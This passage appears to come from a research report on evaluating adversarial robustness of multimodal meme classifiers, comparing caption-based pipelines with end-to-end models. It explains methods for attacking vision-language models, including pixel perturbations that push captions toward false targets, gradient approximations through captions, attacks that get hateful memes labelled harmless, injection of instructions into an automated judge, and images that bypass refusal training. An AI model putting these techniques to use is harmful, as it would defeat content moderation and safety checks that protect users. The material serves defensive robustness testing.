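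The result also depends on whether the attacker knows the encoder used to compare the pictures. In one test, the attack used the same encoder, and the altered pictures looked more similar to the drawings than the unaltered ones did. The check then caught only 37% of attacks and flagged 64% of unaltered pictures.

Fares and colleagues also built an adaptive attack. The caption normally blocks the gradient between the captioner and the image generator, so they trained a small network to connect the two. The attacker could then optimise the picture for both a false caption and a high similarity score. When the check used one encoder, which the attacker knew, detection accuracy was 55%, close to guessing if half the pictures were unaltered. With five encoders, all known to the attacker, accuracy was 75%, and adding random noise to the encoders' parameters raised it to 85%. Every figure is a multiple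 of five points, which suggests that the test used few pictures.

MirrorCheck suits a caption-first pipeline because the pipeline already produces the caption that the check needs. An end-to-end meme classifier would have to generate a caption just for the check, and an attack on the label might leave that caption correct, so the check could miss it.

### Combining several descriptions or answers

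Detecting an attack doesn't reveal what the picture shows, so VALD (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) also tries to recover a correct caption. It makes ten copies of each picture by cropping, blurring, compressing or masking it, and checks whether the encoder's features stay similar. About 95% of unattacked pictures pass and receive an ordinary caption. If a picture fails, the model captions every copy. If those captions differ greatly, a text-only language model merges them, keeping only what most of them mention.

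| Pictures | No defence | FARE | VALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.722 | 0.672 | 0.723 |
| Attacked with MF-ii | 0.268 | 0.570 | 0.716 |
| Attacked with MixAttack | 0.440 | 0.586 | 0.701 |
| Attacked with M-Attack | 0.360 | 0.517 | 0.673 |

*Similarity in meaning between LLaVA's captions and human ones, with changes of up to 16/255*

An ordinary caption took 1.8 seconds. VALD took 1.9 seconds for a picture that passed the first check and 22.9 seconds for one that went through every stage. If 5% of pictures were attacked, VALD's average would be 3.8 seconds. More than 40% of the pictures it flagged would then be unaltered, but these false alarms would only add delay, because merging the captions of an unaltered picture does not make the result worse.

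Kadvil and colleagues tested VALD with existing attacks and did not optimise any of them against the whole defence. M-Attack already relies on random crops, and when VALD used only cropping against it, the captions scored 0.359, no better than without a defence. This suggests that an attacker who also allowed for blurring, compression and masking might defeat the full version, or keep the features stable enough to pass the first check.

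The merging step also relies on most captions being right. For a picture of two motorcycles, most captions mentioned a third, and so did the merged caption. A targeted attack is designed to produce exactly this kind of consistent error. Memes could have the opposite problem, because the language model would discard a small detail that makes a meme hateful if only one or two captions mentioned it. VALD could still replace the captioner in a caption-only pipeline without changes to the text classifier.

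*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) varies the question instead of the picture. In the main version, a language model rewords the question five times and splits each rewording into three simpler questions. For a meme, these might be about which animal it shows and what words it contains. The multimodal model answers all 15 questions using the picture. The language model then combines each set of three answers into one, and the final answer is the majority among the five.

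This effectively turns an end-to-end model into a caption-first pipeline, because a text-only model draws the conclusions from written answers. It resembles Cui and colleagues' query decomposition but doesn't need a separate question for every class.

| Defence | Questions: unaltered | Questions: attacked | Objects: unaltered | Objects: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 44.5% | 62.5% | 24.8% |
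| TeCoA | 78.7% | 68.9% | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| FARE | 82.8% | 70.3% | 64.0% | 51.1% |
| PDA | 87.1% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 57.0% |

*Accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on VQA v2 and on ImageNet-D, a set of generated pictures of objects, with PGD at 2/255*

PDA did better than the hardened encoders at answering questions under attack but worse than FARE at writing captions. In a separate test with a larger LLaVA model, it increased the time per picture from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds. A faster version that only rewords the question and takes a vote needed 5.5 seconds. JPEG compression alone raised accuracy under attack to 68% on questions and 51% on objects, so much of PDA's gain may not require extra questions.

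Xu and colleagues also tested attacks that average the loss over many rewordings, over many ways of splitting the question, or over both. The lowest accuracy was 70% on questions and 53% on objects, so PDA seems to lose little against an adaptive attacker. But averaging over both did less damage than averaging over one, leaving accuracy at 74% and 54%. An attacker who allows for more of the defence shouldn't do worse, so the attacks probably missed the most damaging perturbations.

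The ordinary attack also looks weak. At 8/255, LLaVA without a defence still answered 39% of the VQA v2 questions correctly, whereas the stronger attack in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* reduced the same kind of model to 0% on that dataset at the same budget. That paper also retested several simple prompt changes, such as a warning that the picture might be altered. With a standard encoder, they helped only marginally against the stronger attack. PDA changes the prompt much more thoroughly, but it still needs to be tested against an equally strong attack.

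### Replacing the image to restore safe behaviour

ECSO also removes the image, but it does so because language models' training to refuse dangerous requests often stops working when a request comes with a picture. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the multimodal models it tested gave harmless responses to only about 20% of malicious requests with a picture attached, but to nearly 100% of the same requests without one.

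With ECSO, the model answers normally, then checks whether its answer is harmful. If so, it writes a caption that focuses on the user's question and answers again from the caption alone, with an instruction to be harmless and ethical. On requests whose dangerous content was mostly in the picture, this raised LLaVA's share of harmless responses from 48.8% to 86.4%, averaged over eight categories. (The paper's table lists the starting average as 32.1%, which doesn't match its per-category figures.) The models wrongly flagged at most 4.6% of ordinary requests as harmful, and their scores on general tests barely changed.

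On a set of malicious requests with innocent pictures, 91.8% of LLaVA's responses were harmless when it answered from the caption alone, compared with 85.6% when it had both the caption and the image. This is evidence that a caption-only design can block some unwanted effects of image features that a caption-augmented design lets through.

However, a safety score doesn't measure whether a classifier labels memes correctly. A chatbot could get a perfect score by refusing every request, but a meme classifier that refused to judge would be useless. ECSO also works only if the caption reveals the danger. In the tests, the model had to accurately describe pictures containing phrases such as "hack into someone's bank account" for its safety training to take effect, and a pixel attack on a hateful meme aims to prevent an accurate description.

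Such an attack might not trigger ECSO. If the altered skunk meme made a model answer "harmless", that answer would contain nothing dangerous to prompt a caption and a second attempt. Even if the model did try again, the same vision encoder would process the same altered pixels, so the caption could still describe roses.

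## How should the two designs be tested side by side?

A fair test would change only how the picture reaches the stage that chooses the label, and would attack each version as hard as its design allows. Existing comparisons usually don't meet one of these conditions. The web-agent experiment compared a white-box attack on one version with a transfer attack on another, and many tests of text-based defences used attacks that were not designed to overcome the defence.

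### One model, four versions

A single open multimodal model, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, can supply all four designs.

| Version | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | – | The model reads picture and text and gives a label |
| Self-captioning | The model writes a caption | It reads picture, text and caption and gives a label |
| Caption-only | The model writes a caption | It reads text and caption, without the picture, and gives a label |
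| Caption-augmented | A separately trained copy writes a caption | The model reads picture, text and caption and gives a label |

The vision encoder stays frozen in every version, so none can gain from a better encoder. Each version trains on the same labelled memes, with the same number of attempts to tune its training settings. Every captioner gets the same prompt and length limit, and every version receives the picture at the same size, unlike in the web-agent test.

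Two extra versions would help to interpret the results. In one, the model writes something unrelated to the picture, such as a summary of the moderation rules, before it gives a label. If this helps as much as a caption does, the benefit comes from writing text first, whether or not it describes the picture. In the other, the captioner and the model that chooses the label use different vision encoders. Companies often combine models this way, and an attacker would have to fool both encoders with one perturbation.

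The Facebook memes are good test data because their benign confounders lower the score of a system that ignores the picture. In the main test, every version should receive the meme's words as a separate, unaltered transcript. In a second test, every version can read the words from the pixels, so the attacker can change the words too.

### The same attacker for every version

The attacker has to have equal access to both designs, each treated as a whole system. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) defines access at this level for systems that pass a question from a cheap language model to a stronger one. Its white-box attacker knows every model and every rule for passing questions on, while its black-box attacker sees only what the whole system returns. For a caption-first pipeline, white-box access should include the captioner, the text classifier, both prompts and the method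 of choosing words. Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and the attacker can't work it out by querying the system.

Black-box tests should also give the attacker the same kind of feedback from both designs. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found that their assumptions about what the target returns vary widely, from a bare label to a score for every class. Some papers gave a new attack more information than the older attacks they compared it with. A tester could easily make a similar error here by letting the attacker read the pipeline's captions but see only the end-to-end model's label, because the attacker would then learn more from each query to the pipeline.

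The compute needed for an attack step depends on how much of the system it runs through, so equal numbers of steps don't mean equal effort. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), for example, presents an attack that uses only the vision encoder, which greatly reduces memory use and running time but still works on several models. Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at equal running time. A tester could give every version the same number of GPU hours and plot attack success against time spent. If success against one version is still rising when the time runs out, the robust accuracy measured for that version is not yet a fair estimate.

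The perturbation budget should also vary, for example from 2/255 to 16/255. Testing at only one budget could miss a case where one design does better against small changes and the other against large ones.

### Why a failed gradient attack proves little

Many defences have looked strong only because they deprived gradient-based attacks of useful gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR conference whose designers claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on this effect, which the researchers call obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits the designers had set.

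Obfuscated gradients have several causes, and a caption-only pipeline can have all of them. Choosing a word removes the gradient, and sampling words at random makes it unreliable. If a tester replaces the word choice with a smooth approximation, the gradient may still vanish or explode, because a 30-word caption takes at least 30 rounds of computation, each depending on the previous ones.

An end-to-end model can mislead a tester too. The gradient of the usual loss shrinks as the probability p of the correct label approaches 1. With two labels it is

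∇L = (1 − p) · ∇(z_wrong − z_right)

where the z's are the scores the model gives the two labels. If p is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient is exactly zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published classifier. Dividing all its scores by a constant left every predicted label the same but made PGD much more effective. Smaller rounding errors matter as well, and *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) cites work that identifies them as a basic reason why gradient attacks overestimate robustness.

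Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and a third searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the picture and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to an error. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but two, and more than 10 points lower for 13. It is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

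AutoAttack needs changes before it can test a meme classifier. One of its losses is

−(z_right − z_best wrong) / (z_first − z_third)

where z_first and z_third are the highest and third-highest scores. A classifier with two labels has no third score. If a programmer used the second-highest instead, the loss would be −1 for every correctly classified meme, whatever the attacker did to the pixels. The targeted form that AutoAttack uses by default needs four classes. The plain difference between the two scores, z_wrong − z_right, avoids the problem.

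The caption step is a bigger obstacle, because three of AutoAttack's four attacks need a gradient. Against a caption-only pipeline, AutoAttack would in effect be Square Attack alone. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

A tester has to design an attack for each of the four versions, because an attack that a paper calls adaptive may still be too weak. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 of these defences, taken from leading conferences, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. The new attacks were simpler than those they replaced, but no single strategy worked on all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues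 concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### Attacking through a caption

The most direct attack on a caption-only pipeline starts by finding captions that would fool the text classifier. The tester can caption thousands of other memes, pair each caption with the attacked meme's text and keep those that produce the wrong label. For the skunk meme, "a bunch of roses" would pass this screening. The tester then uses PGD to raise the probability of the chosen caption, as in Show-and-Fool. It makes sense to try several target captions for each meme, starting with those to which the captioner already assigns a fairly high probability.

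Tramèr and colleagues warn against losses that poorly track whether an attack succeeds, and the probability of one caption tracks it imperfectly. If the attack aims for "a bunch of roses", the captioner may instead write "a vase of flowers", which would fool the text classifier just as well even though the probability of the target caption remains low. The tester should therefore run the whole pipeline every few steps and save any picture that flips the label, whatever its caption.

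A second approach lets the gradient of the label pass through the caption. Athalye and colleagues call their method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The system runs normally, but when the attacker computes the gradient, a smooth function takes the place of the step that has no useful gradient. For a caption, the smooth function could be a weighted average of words:

e = Σᵥ p(v) · E(v)

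where p(v) is the captioner's probability for word v and E(v) is the list of numbers that represents v in the text classifier. If the captioner gives "skunk" 60% and "cat" 40%, the text classifier still reads "skunk", but the attacker computes the gradient as if it had read a mixture of the two. The gradient then shows whether a shift towards "cat" would help. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in both directions was far less effective, or failed completely.

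This method requires the captioner and the text classifier to split text into the same units. They do in the matched test, because both come from the same model, but pipelines built from unrelated models may need a conversion step. The approximation may also be poor for long captions, since replacing an early word changes the probabilities of every later word.

The third approach is to sample captions and learn from which ones fool the classifier. If P(c | x) is the probability of caption c for picture x, the average loss over captions has the gradient

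E[ L(h(c, t), y) · ∇ₓ log P(c | x) ]

Here L is the loss of text classifier h on the caption c and text t, and y is the correct label. The formula doesn't require a gradient through h. Suppose the attacker samples four captions. Three mention a skunk and have a loss of 0.1 each, and one mentions a cat and has a loss of 2.3. Subtracting the average loss of 0.65 reduces noise without biasing the result, and gives each skunk caption a weight of −0.55 and the cat caption a weight of +1.65. The next step therefore makes captions about cats more likely.

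Expectation over Transformation, a standard method for testing randomised defences, would fail here if used unmodified. It averages the gradient over random changes to the input. With the random draws held fixed, each sampled caption is still a series of whole words, so every gradient in the average is zero. The sampling formula avoids this by using the gradient of the caption's probability, but it gives little guidance if no sampled caption comes close to fooling the classifier. It therefore works best starting from a picture that the target-caption attack has already altered.

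Query attacks need only the pipeline's output. Some estimate a gradient from how the score responds to tiny changes to the image, but a tiny change rarely alters the caption, so the score usually stays the same. Suya and colleagues note that methods without gradient estimates suit such systems better. Square Attack makes larger changes and can use the text classifier's scores. Other attacks, which need only the label, start from an image that already gets the wrong label and gradually move it closer to the original.

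The tester also needs transfer attacks, including attacks on the shared vision encoder. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used ten substitute models and reported the average, best and worst results, because an attack may look strong with one substitute and weak with another.

For the two versions that see both the picture and a caption, the attack should aim at both together:

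−log P(wrong label | x′, t, c*) − λ · log P(c* | x′)

where x′ is the altered picture, c* is the target caption and λ sets the weight of the caption. Sun and colleagues found that attacks on one component of a language-model system often failed because other components corrected the error, while attacks that took account of both did more damage. Their systems processed only text, but a caption-augmented model could correct errors in the same way.

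### Combining attacks and checking that they work

Every altered picture should go through all four versions, whichever version it was made for. A meme counts as correctly classified under attack only if the version labels it correctly every time:

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ minₐ 1[ f(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ ]

Here a runs over all the attacks, and the bracket is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a version classifies all of 100 memes correctly. One attack then flips 30 labels and another flips 25, with 10 memes in common. The stronger attack alone lowers accuracy to 70%, but robust accuracy is 55% because an attacker can choose whichever attack works on each meme, which flips 45 labels in total.

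Low success rates can still mean that the attacks are weak. Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues list several signs of this, which a tester can turn into checks:

| Check | Result if the attack works properly |
|---|---|
| Increase the perturbation budget | Success rises, and reaches 100% when any change is allowed |
| Take one large step instead of many small ones | Success falls |
| Use only queries instead of full access | Success falls |
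| Try 10,000 or more random perturbations per picture | They find almost nothing that the attack missed |
| Double the number of steps | Success barely changes |

A caption-only pipeline should fail when the attacker may change the pixels without limit, since the attacker could replace the skunk photograph with one of roses. If the attack doesn't succeed even without a limit, its results at a limit of 8/255 can't be used to judge the pipeline's robustness.

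Software errors can also make a system look robust. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD programs in four widely used Python libraries returned the last picture they tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. This would be a serious problem for captions, because a word can change at one step and change back at the next. Pintor and colleagues also describe a sign that an attack isn't truly adaptive. The attack fools the simplified system used to compute it, but not the real one. In a pipeline, this could happen when the attack raises the probability of the target caption but the captioner still writes something else.

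A more demanding check is to plant a weakness and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, keep most of a classifier unchanged but retrain its last layer so that certain pictures at the edge of the perturbation budget get a different label from the unaltered picture. This guarantees that an adversarial example exists, so an attack that can't find one is too weak to test the real classifier. They applied this test to 13 published defences, and the attacks used in the original evaluations failed it for 11 of them.

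Zimmermann and colleagues note that systems with an unusual final stage need their own version of the test. For a caption-only pipeline, the tester could caption a few hundred random perturbations of the skunk picture and pick a caption that differs from the original, perhaps "a small animal on a lawn". A stand-in text classifier would return "harmless" for that caption and "harmful" for all others, which guarantees that at least one permitted picture fools the pipeline. The tester should also record how often random perturbations alone succeed, as Zimmermann and colleagues do, because passing the test is little evidence that an attack is strong if random guessing would pass too.

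### What to record at each stage

For each caption-first version, the tester should take the memes that version originally classified correctly and report how many got a different caption, how many got a caption with a different meaning, and how many got a different label. These figures resemble the edge weights in the web-agent study and show where an attack fails. If most captions change in meaning but few labels flip, the text classifier is robust to the attack or the attacker chose poor targets. If few captions change, the captioner is robust to the attack.

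A good way to judge whether a caption has changed in meaning is to write a few task-relevant questions for each meme in advance, such as "Which animal does the caption mention?", and count a change when an answer differs. Overall similarity is a poor measure, since "a skunk in a field" and "a cat in a field" are very similar sentences. The tester should also ask the same questions about captions of pictures with random noise, to find out how often the answers change without an attack.

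For versions that also take the picture as input, the tester also needs to count the labels that flipped even though the caption kept its meaning. Suppose an attack flips 300 of a caption-augmented model's labels, and the caption is still accurate in 180 of those cases. In those 180 cases, most of the damage probably came directly through the picture, and a better captioner would not have prevented it. The tester can check this by giving the model the original picture with the caption generated from the altered one, and then the altered picture with the original caption, as Chen and colleagues did with written reasoning instead of captions.

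### Fewer points lost can still mean lower accuracy

A pipeline that starts with lower accuracy has less to lose. In this invented example, both versions classify the same 1,000 memes.

| | End-to-end | Caption-only |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 66% |
| Robust accuracy | 50% | 44% |
| Points lost | 30 | 22 |
| Attack success rate on memes first classified correctly | 37.5% | 33.3% |

The caption-only pipeline looks more robust by the last two measures, but it classifies 60 fewer memes correctly under attack. Such a gap in clean accuracy is realistic. In a hateful-meme test in *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit*, the caption-based Pro-Cap classified 52.4% of memes correctly, while GPT-4o, working directly from the memes, got 76.6% right.

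A useless classifier can get a perfect attack success rate of 0%. If half the memes are harmful and the classifier calls every meme harmful, no attack can change its labels, and its clean and robust accuracy are both 50%. Testers should therefore report results for harmful and harmless memes separately. This also shows whether it is easier to get a harmful meme approved or a harmless one removed.

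To separate fragility from low clean accuracy, the tester can also compare the versions on only the memes that all of them classify correctly before the attack. Li and colleagues used only such images in their comparison of transfer attacks. Suppose that in the example above, both versions classify the same 600 memes correctly before the attack, and that under attack the end-to-end model still classifies 400 of them correctly and the pipeline 410. The pipeline would then be no more fragile on these shared memes, and its lower robust accuracy would come from memes it misclassified even without an attack. But the shared memes are probably easier than average, so this result should only supplement the one for all memes.

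### How many memes are enough?

Because every version classifies the same memes, only those that one version gets right and the other gets wrong can tell them apart. Let q be the share of such memes and d the difference in robust accuracy. The number of memes needed is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 · √q + 0.84 · √(q − d²))² / d²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d.

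Suppose that under attack, 15% of memes are classified correctly only by the end-to-end model and 10% only by the caption-only pipeline. Then d is 0.05, q is 0.25 and the test needs about 780 memes. If the two versions' errors are less similar, so that q is 0.40, it needs about 1,250. Testing each version on a separate set would take about 1,560 memes per set, assuming robust accuracies of 50% and 45%. A trial run with 100 memes would give a rough estimate of q.

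With 800 memes, the expected result would be 120 that only the end-to-end model gets right and 80 that only the pipeline gets right. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired results, compares these two counts:

(120 − 80) / √(120 + 80) ≈ 2.8

This is above 1.96, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.6 to 8.4 points. With 200 memes and the same proportions, the counts would be 30 and 20, and the result would be 1.4, which is too low to rule out chance. Many of the attacks on multimodal models described above used only 100 or 200 pictures.

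Four versions allow six pairwise comparisons, and each one adds to the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference. The tester could name one comparison in advance as the main one, or apply a stricter threshold to all six, which would raise the number of memes needed from 780 to about 1,200. Benign confounders share a picture or text with other memes, so the memes are not all independent, and the confidence interval should come from resampling whole groups of related memes. These steps don't account for chance variation between training runs, so the tester should also train every version several times.

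Attacking a thousand memes in several ways takes a lot of computing, so researchers often run reduced tests. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images, about as many as are needed here. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images, left out one of the four attacks and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40. Using fewer images makes a robustness estimate less precise, but using weaker attacks makes it too high. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that results are sensitive to attack settings and implementation details, so a report should list them all.

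### Preprocessing and random captions

Systems usually resize or crop a picture before passing it to a model, and these steps can weaken an attack. Li and colleagues found only a small effect for image classifiers. With each model's normal preprocessing, average accuracy under a simple transfer attack was 87.8% instead of 86.2%.

Preprocessing steps that depend on the content of the picture can affect attack success far more than resizing does. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, attacked systems that find a face, crop it and then identify the person. Attack success fell by up to 78% when the system used a different face detector from the one the attacker had assumed, but the resizing method made little difference. Designing the attack to work with several detectors and resizing methods raised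 success by up to 27%.

Caption-only meme classifiers have a similar step when they find the lettering and paint over it before captioning. If the attacker ignores this step, the pipeline may look robust only because the perturbation no longer fits the cleaned picture. The white-box attack should include the lettering removal, and the end-to-end model should be tested with and without that removal.

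Social networks also compress pictures. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) altered pictures to make a classifier mistake cats for dogs, then saved them as JPEGs. Only 15% of the pictures altered by Square Attack kept nearly all of their effect, as did 2% or fewer of those altered by two other common query attacks. These attacks didn't allow for compression, so a tester should also run attacks that do. Even without compression, the tester should save each altered picture as an ordinary image file and reload it before scoring, because image files normally round brightness to whole levels.

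If a captioner chooses words at random, an attack can appear to succeed by chance. Suppose a pipeline mislabels an unaltered meme 5% of the time because of an unlucky caption. If the attack checks the label after each of 100 steps and stops at the first error, it has a 99.4% chance of recording a success even if the perturbation does nothing. The tester should therefore caption each final picture again, perhaps 20 times, and report how often the label is wrong. For the main comparison, it is simpler to have every version choose the most likely word and run on the same hardware in the same number format.

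### Judges, people and random noise

A program can compare the final label with the correct one, so an automated judge is useful only for deciding whether a caption has changed in meaning. The judge should be a different model from the captioner, and its input should not reveal which design or attack produced the caption. People should check a few hundred of its decisions.

The judge can also be attacked, since an altered picture might make the captioner write an instruction that the judge follows. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) examines how robust language models are as judges but leaves attackers who know a judge's defences for future work. For this test, giving the judge fixed questions with short answers would limit the risk.

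People also have to confirm that the original label still fits each altered meme. Panebianco and colleagues surveyed 127 people about how altered their pictures looked, but this doesn't measure whether the meaning changed. A skunk can still be recognizable in a visibly grainy picture, and even a slight change to a face or a symbol could alter what a meme means. The tester should ask one group of annotators to label the original memes and another to label the altered ones. Annotators often disagree about memes, so some will choose a different label even for unaltered ones. Only a higher rate of disagreement on the altered memes suggests that the attack changed the meaning. This check matters most at 16/255 and above, and for attacks that add words.

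The test should include random noise as a control, to show how often captions and labels change when nobody is trying to change them. Noise can't replace an attack, because random trials can miss rare failures that an attacker would search for. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing that failure.

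*Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* calls its memes with random pixels "adversarial". The paper tested the multimodal model InternVL3-14B both alone and as part of its detector, PatMD, which guides the model with descriptions of past errors.

| System | Original memes | Memes with random pixels | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B alone | 68.25% | 67.75% | 0.50 |
| InternVL3-14B with PatMD | 76.95% | 75.54% | 1.41 |

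*Accuracy on the hatefulness test*

On 2,000 test memes, these losses are about 10 and 28 memes. The plain model lost fewer points but still finished almost 8 points lower. The noise turns some pixels fully black or white, so it isn't a small perturbation in the usual sense, but nobody chose those pixels to change the label. PGD within 8/255 could lower both accuracies much further and might reverse their order.
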